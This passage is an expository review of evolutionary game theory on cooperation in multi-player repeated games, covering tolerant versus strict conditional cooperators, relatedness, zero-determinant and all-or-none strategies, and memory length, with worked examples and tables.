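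The 2024 version covers only noise of up to 10 per cent, which is closer to what people usually mean by mistakes. More forgiving strategies still tend to finish lower, but the estimated penalty shrinks from about 30 per cent of the table to about 6 per cent. The best strategy, DBS, models its partner's normal behaviour to judge whether a defection was an accident. Spiteful Tit for Tat, which came eighth, retaliates once for a single defection and gives up for good after two in a row. Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to be generous when there is noise. Their results support this only in that the penalty for forgiving is smaller there than elsewhere, and the leading strategies were selective about what they forgave.

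*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Nath and Al-amin, 2026) reports a simulation in which rules with a longer memory did better. In a population of 100 players who slipped in 2 per cent of rounds, strategies that consider the last two rounds, as Tit for Two Tats does, ended up with 61 per cent of the population. Cooperation survived until slips reached about 15 per cent. The simulation included only three of the more than 65,000 possible strategies with two rounds of memory, so a rule designed to exploit those three could have changed the result, as Tester did in 1980.

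### Simulations with more than two players

Axelrod's book deals only with players who meet one partner at a time. Its ranking of rules doesn't carry over directly to groups, where a player must decide how many defectors to tolerate as well as how many defections. Simulations of the group game usually start with a limited family of rules and apply selection to them.

Eriksson and Lindgren (2004), in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied groups of two to ten players. Each player makes one move per round, which applies to separate two-player games with every other member. Their rules, like Joshi's, require a minimum number of other cooperators before a player cooperates, from 0 (always cooperate) to n (never cooperate). The population starts with only permanent defectors, and new rules appear by mutation.

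If mutations are rare, the population often settles into a mixture of permanent defectors and a single kind of conditional cooperator. The conditional cooperators require the smallest number of other cooperators that leaves them better off than under mutual defection. For example, if the payoff is 1 for full cooperation and 0.3 for mutual defection, they require three other cooperators in a group of ten, so they tolerate six defectors. As the group size n grows, their share of the population shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the average payoff falls towards that of mutual defection.

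More frequent mutation changes this result. Selection between some of the rules is so weak that mutants can survive for a long time, and more cooperative mixtures then become stable. The range of payoffs that supports a high level of cooperation widens as the mutation rate rises. For some payoffs the population goes through cycles in which cooperation predominates. But the model assumes that each group plays forever, so a conditional cooperator loses nothing by cooperating with defectors in the opening rounds. Eriksson and Lindgren acknowledge that the loss from those early rounds matters a great deal in large groups unless the game is very long.

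Strategies can also forgive over time in groups. Hauert and Schuster (1997) simulated strategies that have limited memory and choose their moves probabilistically. By Eriksson and Lindgren's account, they found that a strategy called Pavlov could succeed in groups as well as in pairs. Pavlov repeats its last move if that move earned a high payoff and otherwise changes it. In a pair, after one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. The all-or-none strategies for larger groups work similarly, in that they respond to even one defector by defecting but forgive everyone a round later.

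Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, studied groups of three, six and ten in which members help one another in randomly chosen pairs. Players followed one of four strategies: always help, never help, help anyone who had helped them at their last meeting (Tit for Tat), or help anyone with a good public reputation. Phelps simulated each possible combination of strategies in a group 100,000 times to estimate the payoffs, then tracked how the strategies' shares changed from 1,000 different starting points.

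Tit for Tat and the reputation strategy coexisted. Tit for Tat did no better than always helping when members seldom met again, but it caught up with the reputation strategy as repeat meetings became more common. With the number of meetings held fixed, defection was slightly more stable in groups of ten than in groups of three.

Relying on reputation could also lower payoffs. In a group of three with one permanent defector, two Tit for Tat players earned 0.45 each, compared with 0.9 if all three had cooperated. Two reputation players earned only 0.15 each. In Phelps's model, refusing to help anyone, even a defector, damages a player's reputation, so the two players who refused to help the defector also stopped helping each other.

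## Do strict or tolerant rules win under natural selection?

In Eriksson and Lindgren's simulations, tolerant conditional cooperators often ended up sharing the population with permanent defectors. Joshi's 1987 model, which can be solved by hand, shows why. A strict rule can take over the whole population and keep defectors out, but only if it is already common. A tolerant rule can spread from a much smaller share of the population, but it never eliminates the defectors.

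### Joshi's model

In Joshi's model, groups of n players form at random in each generation and play a repeated game that lasts M rounds on average. Each player makes one move per round and earns the average of what that move would get against each of the others in a two-player game. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1, mutual cooperation earns c, mutual defection earns s, and cooperating with a defector earns 0. Players can have any tolerance t or always defect.

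Suppose first that the population contains only strict players and permanent defectors, and that strict players make up a share p. In the first round a strict player earns cp on average and a defector earns p + s(1 − p), so the strict player is behind by p(1 − c − s) + s. From the second round on, everybody defects and earns s unless the whole group is strict. A strict player has a chance of p^(n−1) that all the others are strict too, in which case the player earns c instead of s in each of the remaining M − 1 rounds. Strict players therefore do better than defectors when

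p^(n−1) × (M − 1)(c − s) > p(1 − c − s) + s.

Strict players and defectors do equally well at the critical frequency. Above it, strict players increase until no defectors are left. A rare defector then can't spread unless the game is very short.

Defectors can always invade a population that follows a tolerant rule because, as in Taylor's groups, the first few can defect without consequence. But as defectors multiply, more groups contain exactly as many defectors as the rule allows. A conditional cooperator in such a group would end cooperation by defecting, so cooperating earns more there. At some point conditional cooperators' gains in these groups balance their losses in the others, and they coexist with defectors.

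### A worked example

Take groups of five with c = 0.65, s = 0.05 and a game of five rounds on average. For the strict rule, the critical frequency solves

2.4p⁴ − 0.3p − 0.05 = 0,

which gives p = 0.546. The same reasoning works for the tolerant rules, except that cooperation can now continue in groups of several different compositions. The table shows what happens when each rule competes with permanent defectors alone.

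| Tolerance (t) | Share needed to start spreading | Share at which it stops spreading | Average payoff per round at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 100% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 33% | 76% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 15% | 41% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 0.10 |

If everybody defects, the average payoff is 0.05. Players who follow the most tolerant conditional rule, t = 3, keep cooperating as long as one other player does. This rule can spread once about 5 per cent of the population follow it, but it stops spreading at 12 per cent, when the average payoff is only twice that of a population of defectors. With the strict rule, everyone ends up earning 0.65, but selection favours it only once more than half the population follow it.

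In this example, a population can't reach full cooperation in stages by starting with a tolerant rule and moving to stricter ones. Suppose the population has settled at 76 per cent players with a tolerance of 1 and 24 per cent defectors, and a single strict player appears. This player has a 42 per cent chance of joining a group with three tolerant players and one defector. The strict player stops cooperating after the first round, which makes two defectors, and the other three then stop as well. If the chance of another round is always 0.8, the strict player earns about 1.7 over the whole game, compared with 2.2 for the tolerant players. Rare players with stricter rules fail to spread in the other two mixtures for the same reason, so a stricter rule could take over only if many players using it appeared at once.

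Defectors can also coexist with more than one kind of cooperator. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, studied a mixture that Grujić and other colleagues had found in an experiment. Some players nearly always cooperated and some nearly always defected. The rest, if they had cooperated in the previous round, were more likely to cooperate the more their neighbours had. If they had defected, they cooperated with a low fixed probability. In the model, the three strategies can coexist in groups of two, three or four, but the range of starting mixtures that leads to coexistence shrinks as the group grows. Grujić and colleagues could find no coexistence in groups of five and proved that there is none in the limit of very large groups. Their conditional cooperators have no fixed cut-off, and their game never ends, so the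 result doesn't contradict Joshi's. It suggests that unconditional cooperators have difficulty surviving in larger groups even when conditional cooperators are present.

### Why larger groups make it harder to start

In the example, the strict rule needs 55 per cent of the population in groups of five, 79 per cent in groups of ten and 90 per cent in groups of twenty. The share rises because larger groups are less likely to be made up entirely of strict players.

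Longer games help rare strict players much less in groups than in pairs. When the game lasts fifty rounds instead of five, the critical frequency falls from 2.4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent in pairs, but only from 79 to 58 per cent in groups of ten. In pairs, rare strict players can make up for many bad first rounds with one long partnership, but in groups of ten they almost never get one.

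Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this problem well known in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988). They used the linear public goods game with conditional cooperators of every degree of tolerance, as Choi and Huhh later did. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups get larger. For many years afterwards, the usual view was that reciprocity works in pairs but not in sizable groups.

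Boyd and Richerson's model allowed cooperators to meet more often than they would by chance. This is the standard explanation of how reciprocity gets started in pairs, and Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1981 that a small amount of relatedness would be enough. Relatedness here means, roughly, the extra chance that another member of the group has inherited the same strategy from a common ancestor. When a strategy is rare, relatedness is close to the chance that a player using it shares it with any given partner. Boyd and Richerson applied this chance separately to each member of the group, as if every partner were an independent draw.

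Suppose relatedness is 10 per cent. In a pair with a return factor of 1.5, a rare strict player loses 0.175 on average in the first round and has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 in every later round. The strict rule can spread if the game lasts more than about 4.5 rounds. In a group of five with a return factor of 3, the chance that a strict player's four partners are all strict is one in 10,000, and the game has to last about 800 rounds. In a group of ten, the chance is one in a billion, and the game has to last more than 200 million rounds.

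A tolerant rule has a much better chance of spreading when rare. As shown earlier, a group of ten with the same return factor can sustain cooperation with six defectors, so the highest useful tolerance is 6. A rare player with this tolerance needs three of the nine others to cooperate, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, and a game of about 33 rounds is long enough for the rule to spread. Boyd and Richerson's problem is therefore worst for strict rules, the only ones that can keep defectors out.

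Later authors have questioned several assumptions behind this result: that partners' strategies are independent, that the population is infinitely large, that players contribute either everything or nothing, and that nobody makes mistakes.

### Cooperators who come in clusters

Boyd himself later rejected the first assumption. In real populations, group members are related because families stay in the same place for several generations. If one member of a group shares an ancestor with a cooperator, other members are more likely to as well. Cooperators therefore cluster, and average relatedness alone isn't enough to predict how often a cooperator will be grouped with enough other cooperators.

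For example, suppose a cooperator's group has 99 other members, and on average 10 per cent of them also cooperate. Every such group might have about ten cooperators, or one in ten might consist entirely of cooperators while the rest have only one. A rule that requires thirty cooperators would never work in the first case but would work a tenth of the time in the second. In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, Boyd and Schonmann (2019) attribute the independence assumption to Boyd's earlier work and write that this assumption underestimates the chances of rare cooperative strategies, "sometimes badly".

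To calculate the chances properly, Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, modelled populations whose groups exchange a few migrants in each generation. They found that, for a rare strategy, the probability that at least a fraction θ of the group shares it is approximately

(1 − θ)^(1/ρ − 1),

where ρ is the relatedness. With a relatedness of 10 per cent, the exponent is 9. A cooperator in a group of 100 then has about a 4 per cent chance that at least 30 of the others also cooperate. If they were independent draws, the chance would be about one in 50 million.

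This leads to a simple condition for a rare rule to spread. Suppose that players cooperate in the first round and continue if at least a fraction θ of the group cooperated. A rare cooperator usually ends up in a group with too few others and loses a small amount, once. With the probability given above, the group has enough cooperators and the player gains in every round. Because larger clusters are so much rarer than smaller ones, most of the successful groups only just have enough, so the gain per round is about what a cooperator earns at the threshold itself. If the loss and the gain per round are the same size, the number of rounds must exceed

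(1 − θ)^−(1/ρ − 1) − 1.

If the loss is twice the gain, the number of rounds doubles. Schonmann and Boyd give these values:

| Relatedness | Share of the group that must cooperate | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 174 |
| 3% | 10% | 29 |
| 4% | 10% | 12 |
| 7% | 20% | 18 |
| 7% | 25% | 45 |
| 7% | 40% | 887 |
| 7% | 50% | 10,015 |
| 10% | 65% | 12,686 |

Rules that tolerate 80 or 90 per cent defectors can spread from rarity with modest relatedness and games of a few dozen rounds. A rule that tolerates defection by only half the group needs thousands of rounds, and a strict rule has no realistic chance in a large group. The formula depends on the proportion of partners who must cooperate and doesn't include group size. In Boyd and Richerson's analysis, cooperative rules had more difficulty spreading as the number of partners grew.

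The formula assumes that competition within groups is not too strong. Cooperation makes a group more productive, so it grows, and if land or food is limited, its members compete with one another for the extra resources. Schonmann and Boyd tested this effect in simulations with 100,000 groups. In two of these, relatedness was between 11 and 12 per cent and a fifth of the group had to cooperate. For cooperation to spread, the game had to last about 8 rounds when the group's own size only weakly limited its growth, and about 232 rounds when the limit was stronger. The full formula, which includes this competition, predicted 9 and 238. It was less accurate in other simulations, and in the worst case it predicted 31 rounds when about 43 were needed, partly because chance has a large effect on a strategy that is still rare.

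A tolerant rule that can spread when rare is still subject to the limit in Joshi's model. Schonmann and Boyd note that such rules typically end in a stable mixture with defectors, and that the more defectors a rule tolerates, the fewer cooperators there are in the end. They give the example of American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for and most listen to for free. They don't think tolerance can explain cases where nearly everybody contributes, such as warfare among the Turkana of East Africa, in which virtually all men take part although no formal institution forces them to.

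Their explanation is that people punish those who don't take part. Suppose some players punish non-cooperators if enough others in the group are also willing to. A few punishers can be enough to make everyone else cooperate, so the rule can produce high levels of cooperation even with a low threshold, which lets it spread when rare. The number of people needed to keep the arrangement going can therefore be smaller than the number who contribute, whereas in a plain conditional rule the two are the same. But punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs, and the first punishers have to show that they are willing to punish before they know whether there are enough of them.

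### Populations small enough for luck to matter

In the models of Joshi and of Boyd and Richerson, the population is so large that chance plays no part, and a strategy below its critical frequency always dies out. In a finite population, a few strict players might by luck have more offspring than average for several generations and pass the critical frequency. Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara studied this possibility in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (2009).

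Selection is said to favour the strict rule if a single strict player's descendants are more likely to take over a population of defectors than they would be if strategy made no difference to reproduction. That baseline probability is 1/N, where N is the population size. When selection is weak, whether the strict rule is favoured depends on the strict player's average advantage across all frequencies, with more weight on the low ones because a new strategy has to pass through those first. Strict players have a small disadvantage when rare and a large advantage when common, so the average can be positive.

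For pairs, the result is known as the one-third law. Selection favours the reciprocator if the critical frequency is below 1/3. Kurokawa and Ihara found that for groups of n players the limit becomes

(2/(n(n + 1)))^(1/(n−1)).

This is 41 per cent for groups of three, 51 per cent for groups of five and 64 per cent for groups of ten. The critical frequency rises with group size too, so the larger limit doesn't mean that larger groups have it easier. In the linear public goods game, the formula is equivalent to requiring that the number of rounds after the first exceed

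(n − r)(n + 1)/(2(r − 1)).

With a return factor of 3, a group of five needs more than 4 rounds, a group of ten more than about 20, and a group of fifty about 600. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the group's size, much more slowly than in Boyd and Richerson's model, and doesn't depend on cooperators being related.

This result is limited, because a strategy that selection favours in this sense does only slightly better than a neutral one. In a population of 1,000, a neutral strategy takes over once in 1,000 attempts, so nearly every strict player who appears among defectors will leave no lasting descendants. The calculation also assumes that selection is so weak that chance dominates throughout. In a large population where payoffs matter a lot, strict players would almost never drift past the critical frequency, and Joshi's model describes the outcome better.

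### Contributions that can be partial

In the models so far, a player either contributes fully or not at all, so a conditional cooperator stops contributing entirely when there is one defector more than it tolerates. People can usually give less money or do less work when others do less. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (Takezawa and Price, 2010) models players who can vary how much they contribute.

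They found that graded reciprocators could take over the population from a much wider range of starting mixtures than all-or-nothing ones could, and that the range widened as contributions became more productive. Relatedness, or anything else that makes similar players more likely to meet, also helped graded reciprocators much more than all-or-nothing ones. They concluded that earlier models may have underestimated how well reciprocity can do in groups.

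Graded reciprocators do worse when they start out rare among permanent defectors. Takezawa and Price found that they could then realistically spread only if contributing was almost as efficient as it can be while the game remains a dilemma. In the linear game, this means that r/n must be close to 1. In a group of ten, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.7 on balance if the return factor is 3, but only 0.1 if it is 9, which is so little that it hardly matters if nobody reciprocates. Graded contributions therefore make cooperation easier to reach for a population that already has a fair number of reciprocators, but they do little to explain how the first ones survive.

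### Mistakes, and what happens after the strict rule wins

Once the strict rule has taken over, it has the same weakness as Tit for Tat in the two-player game. Without defectors, tolerant players earn as much as strict ones, so their number can rise by chance until defectors can exploit them. The strict rule is therefore only neutrally stable.

Choi and Huhh showed that occasional mistakes solve this problem, because strict and tolerant players then behave differently even when no one is a permanent defector. Suppose a group has nine strict players and one player with a tolerance of 1, and one of the strict players defects by mistake. In the next round, all the strict players stop contributing. The tolerant player is the only one who contributes, loses 1 − r/n, and then stops too. Since tolerance only brings a loss in a strict population, selection removes it.

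The size of the loss depends on how often players slip. With ten players, a return factor of 3, a δ of 0.9 and a slip rate of 1 per cent, the tolerant player earns about 3 per cent less than the strict players over the game. At a slip rate of 0.01 per cent, the difference is about 0.03 per cent, which chance could easily outweigh in a small population. Choi and Huhh prove that the strict rule is evolutionarily stable at any sufficiently low slip rate above zero. Their proof applies to a very large population, where even a tiny disadvantage eventually has an effect.

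Mistakes also make tolerant rules stable because, as described earlier, other players' slips cut short a permanent defector's free ride. Choi and Huhh show that a tolerant rule which can keep out permanent defectors in this way can also keep out every other conditional rule, whether stricter or more lenient. This overturns Joshi's conclusion that defectors can always invade a tolerant population, but only at suitable slip rates. For the group of ten with r = 3 and δ = 0.9, their formulas give these ranges:

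| Tolerance (t) | Slip rates at which the rule is evolutionarily stable |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0, up to about 12% |
| 1 | about 0.5% to 19% |
| 2 | about 4% to 26% |

If players slip in 15 per cent of rounds, the strict rule fails because cooperation breaks down too soon to be worth much, while tolerances of 1 and 2 remain stable. At a slip rate of 5 per cent, all three rules are stable, so a population will keep whichever it already has, even if another would sustain cooperation for longer. At that rate, ten strict players cooperate for about 2.2 rounds on average, while ten players with a tolerance of 2 cooperate for about 9.

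Choi and Huhh distinguish whether cooperation can last from how it starts, and they address only the first. Nearly all their players start as conditional cooperators with the same tolerance. A rare strict player among permanent defectors gains nothing from mistakes, because a mistake there only ends cooperation sooner in the few groups that achieve it.

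## Which strategies keep cooperation stable as the group grows?

The conditional cooperators described so far respond the same way to every outcome on the same side of a fixed cut-off. Players could instead respond differently to each outcome of the last round, and cooperate with some probability rather than always or never. Game theorists have searched this larger set of strategies for ones that sustain cooperation in groups. The best ones all have more trouble as the group grows, though for different reasons.

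### Strategies that respond to the last round

A memory-one strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In a public goods game, the outcome consists of the player's own move and the number of others who contributed, so a strategy for a group of n is a list of 2n probabilities. In a group of five, a player with a tolerance of 1 contributes with probability 1 if three or four of the others contributed in the previous round, and with probability 0 otherwise. Proportional Tit for Tat is also a memory-one strategy, in which the probability of contributing equals the share of the others who contributed.

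In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies give a player surprising control over the two-player game. Whatever the other player does, the two long-run payoffs end up in a linear relation that the first player has chosen. These are called zero-determinant strategies, because the proof makes certain determinants equal to zero. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, showed that they exist for groups of any size. If the game goes on forever, a player can enforce

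others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l.

The baseline l is what everyone earns if all players use the strategy, and s is called the slope.

A generous strategy sets l to the payoff from full cooperation, r − 1, and the slope s between 0 and 1. The other players then lose, on average, s times as much as the generous player, where a loss is the shortfall from full cooperation. With s = 0.9, for example, they lose an average of 0.9 for each unit the generous player loses. The closer the slope is to 1, the more closely the player's payoff matches the others' average, and at s = 1 the two are equal, as in proportional Tit for Tat. A player who always contributes has the lowest slope possible for a generous strategy, which is 0.63 in a group of ten with a return factor of 3.

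### How generous a player can afford to be

Hilbe and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper that a generous strategy resists a defector only if s exceeds 1 − 1/(n − 1). To see why, suppose that n − 1 players use the same generous strategy and one player defects. Let x be the loss of each generous player and y the loss of the defector. Each generous player has n − 2 co-players who lose x and one who loses y, so

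((n − 2)x + y)/(n − 1) = sx, which gives y = x(s(n − 1) − (n − 2)).

The defector loses by defecting only if y is positive, which requires s to be greater than 1 − 1/(n − 1).

In a pair, the defector is the generous player's only co-player, so any positive slope between the player's loss and the co-players' average loss means that the defector loses too. In a group of 100 with one defector, 98 of each generous player's 99 co-players are also generous and lose just as much. Their losses alone bring the co-players' average loss to about 99 per cent of the player's own, so if the slope is lower than that, the defector must be gaining.

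The table shows that this leaves little generosity in large groups. The last two columns compare proportional Tit for Tat with the simplest generous strategy at the limit of its generosity, where a defector just breaks even. They give the chance that a contributor contributes again after one other player has defected, with a return factor of 2.

| Group size | Slope must exceed | Proportional Tit for Tat | Generous strategy at the limit |
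|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 75% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 98.99% | 99.01% |

In a large group, players using either strategy hardly react to a single defector, but small differences in their reactions add up. Suppose a group of ten with a return factor of 3 contains one permanent defector. If the other nine use proportional Tit for Tat, contributions gradually die out, because the strategy makes all ten earn the same, which is possible here only if nobody contributes. If the nine use a generous strategy with a slope of 0.9, they keep contributing 71 per cent of the time. Each earns about 1.2 a round, and the defector earns about 1.9, slightly less than the 2 that everyone earns under full cooperation. With three permanent defectors, the other seven contribute 45 per cent of the time. With a fixed tolerance of 1, the others would always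 contribute if there were one defector but stop contributing if there were two.

### Generous strategies in evolving populations

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 players who could choose among five strategies: always defect, always contribute, proportional Tit for Tat, a generous strategy with a slope of 0.8, and an extortionate one. An extortionate player sets the baseline at the payoff from full defection and so never earns less than the others' average.

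In groups of four, generous players couldn't spread among defectors on their own. A single extortionate or proportional Tit for Tat player earns the same as the defectors, so these strategies can spread by chance, and generous players can then take over. Unconditional contributors can spread among generous players in the same way, which lets defectors return. The population therefore cycled between cooperation and defection.

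In groups of eight, only defectors and extortioners could spread. The bound explains the change, since strategies with a slope of 0.8 resist defectors only in groups of fewer than six. In the simulations, generous players were the most common type only in groups below that size.

In larger groups, a single player also has less influence over how the others learn to play. In another simulation, one player kept the same strategy while the rest of the group tried out different ones. In small groups, the others became more cooperative if that player used a generous, extortionate or proportional strategy. In groups of eight, the others ended up with much the same mix of strategies whether that player used one of these three or always defected.

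Players can regain some influence by acting together. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) studied alliances whose members all use the same zero-determinant strategy. With a return factor of 3, a single player can fix the others' average payoff only in groups of up to three. But an alliance of two-thirds of the group can hold the outsiders' average payoff at zero, whatever the outsiders do and however large the group is. Generous alliances can also become self-sustaining, because once they are large enough, outsiders do best by being generous too. The paper doesn't explain how an alliance would form, and recruiting two-thirds of a large group is itself a collective action problem.

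### The all-or-none strategy

The all-or-none strategy, the group version of Pavlov, is also a memory-one strategy. It contributes if everyone contributed or everyone defected in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

Suppose five players all use this strategy and one defects by mistake. Because they didn't all make the same choice, all five defect in the next round. They have then all made the same choice, so all five contribute in the round after that. With a return factor of 3, the mistake lowers the group's total payoff by 2 units in the first round and 10 in the second. A player who defects on purpose gains 0.4 units in the first round and loses 2 in the second.

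The strategy also keeps out unconditional contributors, who can undermine Tit for Tat and generous strategies. If one of the five players always contributes, that player contributes alone after someone else defects by mistake, while the other four defect. Because the group isn't unanimous, the four keep defecting until the lone contributor also defects by mistake. Unconditional contributors therefore earn less than the others and can't spread by chance.

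A permanent defector is more of a problem. When the others contribute, the group is not unanimous, so they defect in the next round. Everyone has then defected, which makes the group unanimous, so they contribute again. A single permanent defector therefore halves cooperation but does not end it. In a group of ten with a return factor of 3, the other nine earn 1.7 every other round, an average of 0.85, while the defector averages 1.35.

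Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, found that the all-or-none strategy often evolves. They considered every strategy whose move is fixed by the number of contributions in the last round, which makes 4,096 strategies for a group of ten. Games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players made mistakes in 5 per cent of their moves. In groups of two to ten, the population mostly used strategies that contributed after rounds in which everyone or no one had contributed. When only some players had contributed, these strategies mostly defected, though less consistently in larger groups.

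Pinheiro and colleagues varied the error rate in groups of five and found that tolerance evolved when errors were common. At error rates above about 10 per cent, unanimous rounds became rare, and the successful strategies defected in response to a narrower range of outcomes.

The setup behind these results favours large groups, because Pinheiro and colleagues kept r/n at 0.85 when they varied group size. Contributors therefore got back 85 per cent of each unit they gave whatever the group size, while the return factor rose from 1.7 in a pair to 8.5 in a group of ten. In their 2015 paper, Hilbe and colleagues held the return factor at 2.4 and allowed any memory-one strategy. The population's average payoff was close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups but fell sharply in larger ones. The population spent more than 20 per cent of its time close to all-or-none in groups of fewer than five,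 but only 12 per cent in groups of seven, which was still far more than the 1 per cent expected by chance.

### Remembering more than one round

In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) set three requirements for a good cooperative strategy when players can remember several rounds. Players should keep cooperating after everyone has cooperated, return to cooperation within k rounds after a mistake, and retaliate for at least k rounds after being exploited. The only strategies that meet all three are equivalent to an extended all-or-none rule, under which a player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected.

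Longer retaliation can deter defection when cooperation is less productive. In the linear public goods game, their condition for the strategy to be an equilibrium becomes

k ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

One round of memory is enough for any group when the return factor r is 3, but a group of ten needs five rounds when r is 1.2. The number of rounds needed rises with group size but never exceeds 1/(r − 1), rounded up, so at r = 1.2 even a very large group would need only five.

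The condition assumes that mistakes are very rare, and in large groups they aren't. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived a formula for how often a group of all-or-none players contributes. If each player slips in 1 per cent of moves, it gives these rates:

| Group size | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
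| 5 | 94% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 37% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

In a group of 100, somebody makes a mistake in most rounds, so the group is rarely unanimous. Remembering more rounds reduces cooperation further, because a single mistake then sets off a longer period of defection. Zhang and colleagues also let all-or-none strategies with memories of 1 to 50 rounds compete in two-player games. The most common strategy in the long run remembered 16 rounds. Strategies with shorter memories were easier to exploit, and those with longer memories cooperated too little with each other.

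All-or-none players also need to have the same memory length, k. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that cooperation fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero, when two all-or-none players had different memory lengths. In their alternative strategy, a player keeps a running score that rises when the two players make the same move and falls when they don't, and cooperates only when the score reaches a threshold. Pairs with different thresholds could still cooperate at a high rate.

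Zhang, Wu and Wang added tolerance to the all-or-none rule. Their player starts contributing after k unanimous rounds in a row. If the group then stays unanimous for t more rounds, the player overlooks the next round that isn't unanimous. (Here t is a number of rounds, not the tolerance used elsewhere.) By their formula, tolerance raises the contribution rate from 60 to 79 per cent in a group of ten with k = 5, t = 5 and a 1 per cent slip rate. In a group of fifty, it raises the rate only from 9 to about 10 per cent, because five unanimous rounds in a row are so rare. In two-player games, the tolerant rule took over almost completely from ten well-known strategies. But Zhang and colleagues point out that none of those strategies could detect its tolerance and exploit it, as Tester exploited Tit for Two Tats in Axelrod's tournament.

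Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, designed a strategy that reaches full cooperation with copies of itself and never lets a co-player earn more than it does in the long run. Players who have defected more often than the others since the last round of full cooperation accept punishment by contributing while the others defect, until everyone has defected equally often. If one of three players defects by mistake, the other two defect in the next round while that player contributes. All three have then defected once, so they return to cooperation.

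In a group of n players, any strategy that does both things must remember at least n rounds. Murase and Baek's remembers 2n − 1, or 19 in a group of ten. If players using it slip once in 10,000 moves, they contribute 99.9 per cent of the time in pairs and 97.8 per cent in groups of four. A group in full defection recovers only if all but one of its members contribute by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 250 billion rounds in a group of four with that slip rate. A single permanent defector is enough to bring the group to full defection, because it never lets the count even out.

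### Counting the strategies that can last

A strategy that can sustain cooperation may still be hard for a population to find, so Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, estimated how common such strategies are. They call a strategy cooperative if everyone always contributes when the whole population uses it, and defecting if nobody ever does. The "volume of robust strategies" is the probability that a randomly drawn cooperative strategy can resist invasion by every strategy that isn't cooperative. They compare this with the corresponding probability for defecting strategies.

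As groups grow, robust cooperative strategies become rarer relative to robust defecting ones. One reason is that a contributor who switches to defecting gains 1 − r/n, where r is the return factor and n is the group size. If r is 3, this gain rises from 0.4 in a group of five to 0.94 in a group of fifty. Punishment also protects cooperation less in larger groups. If the entire population plays in one group, only strategies similar to Tit for Tat are robust, and they can't sustain cooperation when players make mistakes.

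Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group but easier in a larger population. For any group size, robust cooperative strategies exist if the population is large enough. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports a related result for pairs but doesn't test larger groups. In populations of 1,000 where new strategies appeared often, players cooperated nearly all the time, even when cooperating cost almost as much as it gave the partner. With 100 players, they cooperated much less. Cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators become too lenient by chance, and in a large population a steady supply of new strategies slows this drift.

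Stewart and Plotkin found that longer memory makes robust cooperative strategies relatively more common, because players who remember more rounds can punish rare defections better. They then let memory and strategies evolve together in a population of ten, with a return factor of 1.2. When players met in pairs, memory grew longer, cooperators replaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection stayed dominant.

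Later studies of pairs support the result on memory. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) proves that stable cooperative strategies exist for every memory length, and *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that long-memory strategies promote cooperation better than short-memory ones. Neither shows that memory would help as much in a large group, where Stewart and Plotkin found its effect weakest.

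The volume of robust strategies counts every strategy as equally likely to appear, but people are more likely to try simple rules than random lists of probabilities. It also measures only how well a strategy resists replacement once everybody uses it, not how a rare strategy becomes common. Chance can still replace a robust strategy with a less robust one that cooperates just as much, and defectors can then invade. Stewart and Plotkin note that they left out spatial structure, migration and players' ability to recognise one another in later games.

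Stewart and Plotkin's definition of cooperation also excludes populations in which some players always defect, such as Joshi's stable mixtures of tolerant players and defectors. By their measure, the tolerant rule fails because defectors can invade it, even though players in such a mixture can earn several times as much as players in a population of defectors.

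## What changes when the public good survives some defectors?

Cooperation in the linear public goods game has to rely on what happens in later rounds. If the public good has a production threshold, the group gets the whole benefit once m of its n members contribute. The group can then have n − m defectors without losing any of the benefit, and a member can gain by contributing even if the game has only one round.

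Suppose a group of five needs three contributors to produce a public good. The good is worth 1 to every player, including those who didn't contribute, and each contributor gives up 0.2.

| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 |

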